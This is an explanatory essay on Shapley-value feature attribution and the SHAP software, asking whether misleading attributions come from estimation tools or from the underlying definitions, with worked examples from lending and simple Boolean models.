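# Are the failures of Shapley-based feature attribution due to the tools or to the definitions?

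## What do Shapley-based attributions compute?

Feature attribution methods are used to explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, a method gives every input of the model, called a feature, a positive or negative number for its part in that prediction. The best-known methods use the formula for the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to value each player's position in a cooperative game. In practice, the numbers usually come from SHAP, a software package that computes them or, more often, estimates them.

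People sometimes draw wrong conclusions from Shapley-based attributions. The software may estimate its target quantity badly, or the target may be the wrong quantity, in which case a better algorithm would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. To tell which is happening, we need to know what the target is.

Lending is an everyday example. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) lists credit scoring first among its applications, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) names lending among the fields where biased decisions have serious consequences. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, using income, existing debt and years in the current job. The average estimate over all applicants is 0.80. For one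 applicant the model returns 0.55, and the bank refuses the loan. An attribution for this refusal might give income −0.05, debt −0.25 and job +0.05. These add up to −0.25, the difference between this applicant's estimate and the average. A loan officer who saw these numbers would probably tell the applicant that the loan was refused because of the debt, and the applicant would probably pay some of it off. Whether the numbers justify either action depends on how they were computed.

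### From a prediction to a game

For some models, feature contributions can be calculated without game theory. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both inputs uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that each averages 0. Changing one feature has the same effect on the output whatever the value of the other, so each feature's contribution is unambiguous. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the first feature adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the average prediction and the second subtracts 3 × 1/3 = 1. The contributions cancel, and the model returns its average, 4.

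Measuring a feature's contribution by varying it alone, holding the rest fixed, and averaging the change in the prediction can fail when features interact. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed this with a model that returns 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1. For the input (1, 1), hiding either value leaves the output at 1, because the other value guarantees it. Varying one feature at a time therefore gives both features a contribution of 0 and leaves the prediction unexplained. Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by considering every subset of the features, which includes the case where both values are missing.

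To describe that remedy, let f be the model and N = {1, …, n} its features. The instance is the input x whose prediction we want to explain, here the refused applicant's three values. A coalition S is any subset of the features, treated as known and fixed at the instance's values, while the rest are treated as unknown. The characteristic function v assigns each coalition a value v(S). The features and the characteristic function together form a game whose players are the features.

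In the game behind SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The value with no features known, v(∅), is the average prediction, 0.80 in the loan case, and the value with all features known, v(N), is the prediction for this applicant, 0.55. The value v({debt}) is the expected output when the bank knows only the applicant's debt. Computing it requires a rule for filling in income and job history, and the rules in use (conditional, interventional and baseline) can give different answers when features are correlated.

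### The formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of the changes in v when i joins each coalition that lacks it. Writing s for the number of features in S,

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. When v is the model's expected output given S, and nobody has approximated anything, the result is the exact SHAP score.

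The factorials come from counting the orders in which features can be revealed. Suppose we reveal the features one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and record how much the expected prediction changes when we reveal feature i. The weight on S is the probability that the features revealed before i are exactly those in S. With three features, debt comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, half the time after income and half the time after job, so the four weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random."

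Three features make only eight coalitions. Thirty make more than a billion, which is why practical tools seldom evaluate the formula as it stands.

The case for this particular average rests on four axioms. In the form that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use, adjusted for an average prediction that need not be zero, they are:

- Efficiency: φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅). The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
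- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. Two features that make the same difference everywhere get the same score.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ = 0. A feature that never changes the value of a coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w. If the bank adds together the outputs of two models, the score of debt in the total is the sum of its scores in the two.

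Game theorists normally require v(∅) = 0, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko first subtract the average prediction from every coalition's value. This doesn't change any score, because the subtracted term cancels in each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

*Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, sets out the only three axioms Shapley needed. The first implies the null-player condition. Under this axiom, if a coalition T carries the whole game, meaning that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, then the scores within T must add up to v(T). If feature i is a null player, the game is carried both by the full set N and by the set of all features except i. The scores in each set therefore add up to v(N), and since the two totals differ only by φᵢ, φᵢ must be 0.

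The formula above is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. This result determines how to divide up a game once someone has supplied v, but it places no condition on v itself, so the formula still produces attributions when v is badly chosen.

### A worked example

Take the model f = x₁ AND x₂, which returns 1 when both of its binary inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. Assume the four possible inputs, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), each have probability 1/4.

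When neither feature is known, the model returns 1 on one of the four possible inputs, so v(∅) = 1/4. When only x₁ = 1 is known, the model returns 1 if x₂ = 1, which is true half of the time, so v({1}) = 1/2. Likewise, v({2}) = 1/2. When both features are known, v({1,2}) = 1.

Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Change when x₁ joins | Change when x₂ joins |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
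| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Each feature scores 3/8. The scores sum to 3/4, the prediction of 1 minus the average of 1/4, as efficiency requires.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same numbers in a second way, which shows more clearly how the formula handles interactions. Each feature alone raises the expected output by 1/4. Together they raise it by 3/4, which is 1/4 more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither feature produces that surplus alone, so the formula splits it evenly, and each gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. For the OR model that one-at-a-time variation failed on, the average prediction is 3/4. Either feature alone raises it by 1/4, to 1, and both together also raise it by 1/4. The features are redundant, so the interaction is now −1/4, and each feature gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, which is positive, as it should be.

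The even split is a reasonable fairness convention, since neither feature could have produced the surplus without the other. But it makes 3/8 a share of a total, and there may be no single experiment on the model that produces a change of that size.

### A score of zero

Under the null-player axiom, a null player always scores 0. A feature can also score 0 without being a null player, because the score is an average in which positive and negative changes can cancel.

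*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At the instance (1, 1), with uniform inputs, the coalition values are v(∅) = 3/4, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 5/4 and v({1,2}) = 1. Feature 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets the whole 1/4 difference between the prediction and the average output, although it has no effect on the output when x₁ = 1.

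Such cancellations can occur at every data point, not just at a single instance. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives an example in which the data lie on a ring in the plane and the model depends on both coordinates, yet the first coordinate scores exactly 0 everywhere on the ring. The interventional method fills in absent features by drawing each coordinate separately, so it evaluates the model at points off the ring, where there are no data. The paper uses a linear program to choose the model's values at those points so that the changes cancel everywhere on the ring. Nobody would meet this model by chance, but it shows that a feature can affect the model's output even if it scores 0 at every data point, so those scores alone don't make it safe to ignore.

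### How the formula came to explain predictions

Shapley devised his value to solve a problem in game theory, not to explain model predictions. *A value for n-person games* starts from the idea that players who must evaluate every prospect before them need to be able to evaluate the prospect of playing a game. It derives the value from three axioms and lists the assumptions Shapley inherited from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory: utility is objective and transferable between players, games are cooperative, and a characteristic function adequately represents a game.

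The last assumption does not automatically hold in machine learning. A coalition of traders has its own worth, which is what its members could obtain by dealing only with one another. But the bank's model needs all three values to return anything, so whoever applies the formula has to invent an output for cases like "debt known, income and job unknown".

A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with the idea of using Shapley values to explain single predictions. The two had already examined all subsets of features in 2009, but they retrained the classifier on each subset to get its output. In 2010 they kept one trained model and averaged its output over all possible values of the absent features, treating every value as equally likely. They proved that the resulting contributions are the Shapley values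 of a game, and they gave a sampling algorithm to make the computation feasible. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a patient's breast cancer will probably not recur, and the explanation attributes this mostly to a low number of positive lymph nodes. They report that oncologists found such explanations very useful, but they give no measurements.

Their 2013 paper used one definition for both classification and regression. It also allowed any distribution in which the features are independent, instead of assuming that all values are equally likely, so a rare income no longer had to count as much as a common one. This time they ran a controlled experiment with 122 students, and the results suggest that the explanations improved people's understanding of the model.

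In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) argued that one additive representation unifies the existing methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the name SHAP. The paper defines a class of explanations that approximate the model's output as a baseline plus one number for each present feature, and it places six earlier methods in that class. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network.

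The theorem in that paper is a uniqueness result like Shapley's, but from different premises. Local accuracy requires the numbers to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. Only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods not built on Shapley values violate local accuracy or consistency, which is a large part of why SHAP displaced its rivals in so many textbooks and toolkits. But the theorem holds for a given way of turning "present" and "absent" into inputs for the model, and changing it changes which numbers are the unique solution.

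Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional expectation, v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. They explained that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so the expectation replaces the output that the model cannot give. They also noted that exact computation is hard and offered two optional simplifying assumptions, independent features and a linear model. The founding paper therefore openly acknowledged a gap between the quantity it defined and the quantity it computed.

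They also tested the scores against human judgement. In one task, a sickness score was 5 when a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 with neither. When 30 people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms, their most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's. A second task used 52 people. This is decent evidence that the Shapley division matches people's sense of fair credit in models small enough to keep in mind, but a loan officer who reads off a reason for a refusal is doing a different task.

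### From the formula to the number on the screen

Between Shapley's theorem and the −0.25 beside the applicant's debt lie five links, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Shapley's formula turns a game into one score per feature. The averaging can cancel or blur exactly the information that the user wanted.
2. The game fixes what it means for a feature to be absent. A characteristic function that does not match the user's question yields a correct answer to a different question.
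3. The estimation algorithm replaces the full sum with something affordable. It may stop too early or lean on an assumption, such as independence, that the data violate.
4. The code carries out the algorithm on background data, a sample of inputs from which it fills in the absent features. The code may contain a bug, and the sample may be too small or may come from the wrong population.
5. The reader draws a conclusion from the displayed number. The conclusion may be one that even a perfect score would not support.

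A tool is at fault when the software returns something other than the quantity it is meant to compute, because of a problem in the algorithm, the code or the data. If the quantity is computed exactly but doesn't mean what people use it to mean, the fault is in the definition, and it enters through the formula or the game. Practitioners tend to think about the algorithm first, because it has settings they can adjust. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the characteristic function, which defines the game, "often the most consequential modelling choice" and the source of much of the later disagreement.

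Background data fit this scheme less neatly than the rest, since they are an input to the computation and also define what "average" means. In the AND model, if x₁ = 1 in 90 per cent of the population and x₂ = 1 in half of it, independently, the average prediction is 0.45, with v({1}) = 0.5 and v({2}) = 0.9. At the instance (1, 1) the first feature then scores 0.075 and the second 0.475, whereas both scored 0.375 under uniform inputs. The scores differ only because the population changed. Nearly everybody has x₁ = 1, so learning it moves the expectation very little. Whether 0.075 is an error depends on which population the user meant to compare with, and a screen that shows only the score does not show this dependence.

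The reader's interpretation of an attribution deserves as much suspicion as the software. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that people in high-stakes fields often mistake these for causal effects. Even if we consider only the model and ignore causation in the outside world, an attribution doesn't predict how the output will change when an input changes. In the AND model with uniform inputs, each feature scores 3/8 when both are 1, yet switching either one to 0 takes the prediction from 1 to 0. In the OR model, each scores 1/8, and switching either one changes nothing. The refused applicant therefore can't infer from the attribution that paying off the debt would recover 0.25.

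## How can a fault in the tool be told from a fault in the definition?

Suppose a bank's model returns 1 (approve) for applicants with a high income and 0 (refuse) for everyone else. The model also receives each applicant's district but ignores it. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and in the bank's records they all live in the north, while everyone else lives in the south. For an approved applicant from the north, the software gives income and district a score of 0.25 each. The loan officer expected district to score 0 because she knows the model ignores it.

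Whether the software has miscalculated depends on which game it should have solved. In the conditional game, absent features take values that fit the known ones. Living in the north implies a high income, so learning only the applicant's district raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Income and district each add 1/2 if revealed first and nothing if revealed second, so each scores 0.25. In the interventional game, the absent income is drawn from the whole population, whatever the district, so learning the district leaves the expected output at 1/2. Income then scores 0.5 and district 0. The 0.25 on the screen is therefore correct for the conditional game and wrong for the interventional one.

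### Two faults and a misreading

The loan officer's complaint is about a gap with two parts:

displayed score − expected score = (displayed score − exact score) + (exact score − expected score)

The tool is at fault when the displayed score differs from the exact score φᵢ(v), where v is the game that the software should solve. The definition is at fault when the exact score differs from the score that the intended use requires. Often the use requires only that the scores meet some condition, such as a feature scoring zero or one feature ranking above another. The definition is then at fault if the exact scores break that condition.

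The two faults can occur together, and they can cancel out. If the exact Shapley score is 0.25, the intended use requires 0, and the software underestimates by 0.25, the software reports 0 and hides both faults. More accurate software would then make the explanation look worse, because it would report a score closer to 0.25.

Nobody can measure a tool fault without first specifying the characteristic function, v. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without v underdetermined. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper leaves v open to dispute, because it defines the conditional game but permits the simplifying assumption that features are independent. That simplification is a tool fault wherever it changes the scores, but only if the auditor takes the stated definition, rather than the simplified game, as the target.

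A sound score can also mislead people who misinterpret it. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers in published applied papers have mistaken scores for causal effects, for the change in the prediction when a feature rises by one unit, or for a sign of how much the feature matters to the underlying phenomenon.

We can tell a misreading from a fault in the definition by checking what the score's proposers said it would mean. According to *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024), the reading that a score of 0 indicates no contribution comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. If a decisive feature gets an exact score of 0, that is a problem for the definition, because a reader who concludes that the feature contributes nothing is using the score as its proposers intended. A reader who treats the score as the effect of a one-unit change has misread it. The line is not always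 this clear, since a score that nearly everyone misreads in the same way is arguably badly designed.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long drawn a similar distinction, between verification and validation. Under the current standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025), verification means checking whether the products of a development activity "conform to the requirements of that activity", and validation means checking whether the product "satisfies its intended use and user needs". A fault in the tool is a failure of verification, and a fault in the definition is a failure of validation.

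*Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, by Jebeile and Ardourel, describes two parts of verification in scientific computing. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program. Solution verification checks whether the program's output approximates the true solution of the equations well enough. For SHAP, code verification would catch a programming error, and solution verification would catch an algorithm that stops sampling too early.

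Jebeile and Ardourel also describe the method of manufactured solutions, in which the tester chooses a solution and then constructs a problem that has it. We can test attribution software the same way. For Štrumbelj and Kononenko's linear model, the exact scores at (1/2, 1/3) are 1 and −1, so if software returns anything else, beyond rounding error, the fault is in the tool. We can establish this without deciding what makes a good explanation.

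A definition fault is harder to establish, because the exact score always matches its own definition. The critic needs an independent standard for what the score should be, and the field has not agreed on one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) complain in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that nobody has formally stated the problem that explanation methods should solve, so the methods lack evidence that their explanations are correct.

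Critics have proposed their own standards, which can conflict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects to methods that give importance to features with no statistical association with the quantity being predicted. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, require a feature to score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

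Suppose one instrument records the temperature plus a random error, and another records only that error. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the temperature exactly. The error reading has no association with the temperature, so by the statistical standard it should not count as important. But changing it changes the model's output, and every set of features that guarantees the prediction includes it, so by the logical standard it must not score 0. No score for the error reading satisfies both standards. A critic who claims that the definition is at fault therefore has to defend the standard as well as the calculation.

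### Why one bad score does not identify the fault

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued that an experiment can never test a hypothesis alone. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Together with Newton's other assumptions, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Something in Newton's system had to be wrong, but the experiment could not show whether it was the idea of particles or an assumption about how water acts on them. Philosophers now call this the Duhem problem.

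A bad attribution raises the same problem. We expect district to score 0 because we assume that the game, the algorithm, the code and the background data are all right, and that a feature the model ignores should score 0. If district scores 0.25 instead, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which from the score alone. A score that looks right doesn't confirm them all either, since errors can cancel.

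Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient without taking the body apart, not to a watchmaker, who can remove each wheel and examine it. With SHAP, we are often closer to the watchmaker. For a small model, we can compute the Shapley value without the SHAP software. We can also replace the algorithm or the game while keeping the rest fixed.

This separation is not always possible. Jebeile and Ardourel discuss the philosopher Eric Winsberg's argument that verification and validation cannot be cleanly separated in complex simulations, because scientists can rarely prove that the output is close to the true solution. They reply that formal methods, which use logic to prove properties of programs, increasingly make the separation possible, though not in every field.

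For SHAP, how well a fault in the tool can be measured depends largely on the game. The interventional game with a fixed set of background rows is a finite calculation, so the exact Shapley values can in principle be found, though this may take a lot of computation. The conditional game needs the probability of every combination of absent values given the known ones, which a sample of data does not supply. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that approximation quality is hard to measure for this game because the true expectations are unknown except in very simple cases, such as synthetic data. With real data, an auditor may therefore be unable to say how large the tool fault is.

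### Four tests

Each test below changes or removes one part of the computation. In the table, a "bad score" is one that conflicts with a standard the auditor has already chosen.

| Test | Expected result if the tool is at fault | Expected result if the definition is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the score exactly | The bad score disappears | The bad score remains |
| Increase the sampling effort | The score approaches the required value | The score settles at a bad value |
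| Change the algorithm, keep the game | The score changes | The score stays the same |
| Change the game, keep the algorithm | The bad score usually remains | The bad score can disappear |

Exact computation is the most informative test because it removes the estimation algorithm. For the interventional game, this means running the model on every coalition combined with every background row. Ten features and 100 rows require 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 runs, which an ordinary computer can manage for most models. Thirty features with the same number of rows require about 107 billion runs. Faster exact algorithms exist for some kinds of model. Marques-Silva and Huang point to one for classifiers represented as a restricted class of logical circuits. That algorithm allowed the software's estimates to be compared with exact scores for that class.

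When exact computation would take too long, the auditor can draw more samples and see how the estimates change. Similarly, simulation scientists who have no exact solution check whether, and how fast, the output converges as the grid becomes finer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*. If an algorithm averages over randomly drawn orders of the features, its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so 16 times as many draws should cut the error to a quarter.

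The following figures are invented. Each row is for a feature that should score 0.

| | 100 samples | 1,600 samples | 25,600 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Feature B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.255 |

Feature A's estimates fall to a quarter of their previous value at each step and approach 0, so the bad score at 100 samples was a tool fault that more computing time fixes. Feature B's estimates converge just as quickly, but to 0.25, so more sampling won't bring them to 0. Real estimates would be noisier, so an auditor should repeat each run several times before inferring a trend from three estimates.

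Feature B's 0.25 does not yet prove a fault in the definition, because an algorithm can be biased, meaning that its error does not average out over repeated runs. Chen and colleagues classify path-dependent TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models, as biased but free of variance. It gives the same answer every time, so its stability is no evidence of accuracy. The background data can also cause an error that repeated runs do not reveal. If the auditor samples more feature orders but keeps the same 100 background rows, the estimates will settle on the exact score for those rows, which may differ from the score for the population.

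Running a different algorithm on the same game can expose such a bias. Chen and colleagues make this test easier to design by classifying 24 algorithms separately by how they fill in absent features and how they estimate the Shapley value. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, and interventional TreeSHAP, which works only with trees, both target the interventional game. Given the same model and background rows, they should agree once KernelSHAP has enough samples. If they still disagree, at least one has a tool fault. Agreement means the score probably comes from the game rather than the algorithm, although both methods could share a bug or an unsuitable set of background rows.

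The auditor has to check that the game has stayed the same, and a method's name is a poor guide to which game it uses. Chen and colleagues list path-dependent TreeSHAP as an attempt at the conditional game, so despite the shared name, it can disagree with interventional TreeSHAP on correlated data even if neither is wrong by its own definition.

The last test changes the game but keeps the algorithm. In the invented bank example, switching from the conditional to the interventional game changes the district's exact score from 0.25 to 0, even though Shapley's formula stays the same. Létoffé and colleagues built a practical version of this test, called sSHAP. They replace the model with a function that returns 1 when the model's output is the same as, or close enough to, its output for the instance being explained, and 0 otherwise. They then adjust the training data to match and run the ordinary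 SHAP software on the result. This changes the values of the coalitions but not the method of estimation.

If a bad score disappears under the new game, the old game is probably at fault, but the new one may just be easier to estimate. If a model returns an enormous value for one rare input, estimates for the old game will vary widely depending on whether the sample includes that input. The replacement function never returns more than 1, so much of this instability goes away. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that both SHAP and sSHAP only approximate their exact scores, so comparing the two cannot by itself rule out a difference in estimation error, though comparing exact scores for both games would.

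### The claim about earlier criticisms

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva use the distinction to sort the published criticisms of SHAP, and count only failures of exact scores against the theory. They cite eleven papers from 2019 to 2022 that identified limitations, and argue that most of these can be attributed to the results of existing tools and not necessarily to the theory. They consider the later examples, in which exact scores rank features badly, "far more problematic", because better software could not remove them.

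Marques-Silva and Huang had already complained that earlier critics studied practical tools without asking whether the definition itself had fundamental limitations. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) calls problems found with the software "practical limitations" and problems found independently of it "theoretical limitations". The two can occur together, and *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, reports experimental evidence of flaws in both the earlier definitions and the SHAP tool.

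A bad estimate of a Shapley score cannot discredit the definition if nobody has computed the exact score. However, a mathematical proof can reveal a fault in the definition without anyone computing a score for a particular model. A critic may also use the software to illustrate an objection that applies equally to exact scores, so relying on the software does not by itself limit the objection to the tool.

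The principle also limits the evidence to very simple models, such as restricted kinds of decision tree, because Létoffé and colleagues note that exact scores are feasible only for these. One such model can refute the claim that exact scores always rank features correctly, but it cannot show how often they fail in the much larger models that banks and hospitals use.

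## How far do the tools depart from the exact values?

To measure a tool fault, an auditor needs the exact score, which is often impractical to compute. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, reaching about 10¹⁸ for sixty features, and even a single coalition's value can be hard to compute.

### When exact scores are within reach

A clever algorithm might find the scores without visiting every coalition. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the features are independent, a fast method for computing either the exact scores or the model's average output yields a fast method for computing the other. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. To show the other direction, suppose the features are binary. A feature's score then depends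 only on the total value of the other features' coalitions of each size, calculated once with that feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0. Averaging the model's output under n different sets of feature probabilities gives enough linear equations to solve for those totals.

For linear regression and decision trees, the average output is easy to compute, so exact scores are too. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations, computing exact scores is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy an arbitrary logical formula. All known algorithms for that counting problem take exponential time in the worst case. Correlated features make exact scores even harder to compute. If the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which all the correlation comes from one shared variable, the problem is #P-hard even for trivial classifiers.

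Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, gave a fast exact algorithm for a large family of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, again with independent features. The circuit must be decomposable, meaning the inputs to each AND gate depend on different features, so their probabilities multiply. It must also be deterministic, meaning no two inputs to an OR gate can be true at once, so their probabilities add. If either property is missing, the problem becomes #P-hard. Decision trees with binary features convert easily into circuits with both properties.

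Exact scores are also easy to compute from a truth table, which lists the model's output for every possible input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the table. But the table has 2ⁿ rows, so this helps only with small models.

For formulas that are an OR of several ANDs, Arenas and colleagues proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate every score to within a small percentage of its true value or reliably decide which of two features has the lower score. Sampling can still bring an estimate to within, say, 0.01 of the true score. But it can't efficiently tell a score of 0 from a score of 10⁻⁹, or rank two features whose scores are that close, so a ranking can be wrong even when the estimates are close to the true scores.

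All of these hardness results concern the worst case. A particular bank's model may be much easier.

### Estimating from random orders

Permutation sampling directly applies the random-order reading of Shapley's formula. It draws some feature orders at random instead of going through all of them. For each order drawn, it credits every feature with the change in expected output when that feature appears. It then averages each feature's credits over the sampled orders.

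In the loan example, the average prediction was 0.80 and the applicant's was 0.55. Suppose the expected output is 0.60 when the bank knows only the debt and 0.52 when it also knows the income. Adding the features in the order debt, income, job then gives −0.20 for debt, −0.08 for income and +0.03 for job. Suppose the expected output is also 0.79 with only the income known and 0.83 with income and job known. The order income, job, debt then gives −0.28 for debt. Averaging these two orders gives an estimate of −0.24 for debt. If the two remaining expected outputs are 0.89 with only the job known and 0.62 with debt and job known, the average over all six orders is −0.25, the exact score.

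The credit for debt has a standard deviation of about 0.036 across the six orders, so the typical error is about 0.004 with 100 random orders and about 0.0004 with 10,000.

The credits add up to −0.25 in every order, so even estimates from a single order satisfy the efficiency axiom, though they may be far off. Checking that the displayed scores add up correctly therefore doesn't show whether the sampling was adequate.

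### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP turns the same problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that adding up the numbers in a coalition comes as close as possible to that coalition's value. It minimises

Σ wₛ [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the inner sum runs over the features in S, the outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one, and the φᵢ must add up to v(N) − v(∅). For a coalition of s features out of n, the weight is

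wₛ = 1 / [ s (n − s) C(n, s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one feature weighs 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

When every coalition is included, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, trace this theorem to Charnes and others (1988). In the AND model, each feature alone raises the expected output by 1/4, and the two numbers must add up to 3/4, so the best fit gives each feature 3/8. The additive model fits badly, missing the value of both single-feature coalitions by 1/8, but its coefficients are still the Shapley values.

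In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of coalitions. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes it as drawing coalitions with probability proportional to their weights and solving the regression on that sample. The error again shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and it is zero once the regression includes every coalition.

Each coalition in the regression provides information about every feature's score, so the method uses each model run efficiently. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee found regression much more accurate than averaging over orders for two decision trees, a dense one with 10 features and a sparse one that used 3 of 100. But Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, still describe KernelSHAP as slow and its estimates as highly variable.

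### Errors from the background data

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) illustrates the size of the error from a background sample with a small example. The model adds up four inputs, and the instance is (1, 2, 3, 4). The background sample has 100 rows, with each input drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. Each input has a population mean of 5, so the exact scores are −4, −3, −2 and −1. The software returned −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

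We should expect errors of this size. In a linear model like this one, the error in a feature's score is the error in its background average. With 100 rows, that error is typically about 0.29, and the largest here is 0.34. Halving the typical error requires four times as many rows.

The order of the four features survived because their exact scores are a full point apart. Features with equal or nearly equal scores are less safe. In the AND model at the instance (1, 1), both features score exactly 3/8 under uniform inputs. Now let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of background rows in which x₁ and x₂ equal 1. Working through the formula for the interventional game gives

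φ₁ − φ₂ = p₂ − p₁

So the feature that happens to equal 1 less often in the sample gets the higher score. With 100 rows, the gap between the two scores is typically about 0.07, or nearly a fifth of the score. Enumerating every coalition exactly does not change this gap.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found, in a deep-learning model, that larger background sets gave more stable scores and rankings. It recommends using as many rows as computing resources allow, possibly the whole training set. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of rows. The study covered only one dataset and one model, which is limited evidence for such general advice, but the statistical reason for using more rows applies widely.

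### The 2023 comparison

To check the SHAP tool against exact scores, Huang and Marques-Silva trained a read-once decision tree on each of six datasets with binary features and binary classes from a public benchmark collection. A read-once tree tests each feature at most once on any path from root to leaf. They then converted the trees into deterministic, decomposable circuits, for which exact scores are feasible to compute.

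The exact calculation assumed uniform inputs, so they gave SHAP a dataset of uniformly sampled inputs to make the two methods comparable. They compared the methods on every possible input to each model, 3,200 instances in all.

SHAP's scores never equalled the exact ones. Huang and Marques-Silva did not find this very surprising, so they compared how the two sets of scores ranked the features and counted the pairs that SHAP placed in the wrong order. The table gives their results, with the number of feature pairs added for scale.

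| Dataset | Features | Pairs | Instances | Exact order | More than 4 pairs wrong | Wrong pairs never exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 15 | 64 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| mux6 | 6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| xd6 | 9 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 448 | 32 |
| 3Of9 | 9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 60 | 12 |
| mof3710 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 16 |
| par5+5 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 723 | 16 |

SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for 113 of the 3,200 instances, or 3.53 per cent. It put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order in about 70 per cent of instances, and more than eight in nearly 30 per cent. Huang and Marques-Silva concluded that SHAP is a flawed tool for measuring feature importance in a way that relates to exact Shapley values.

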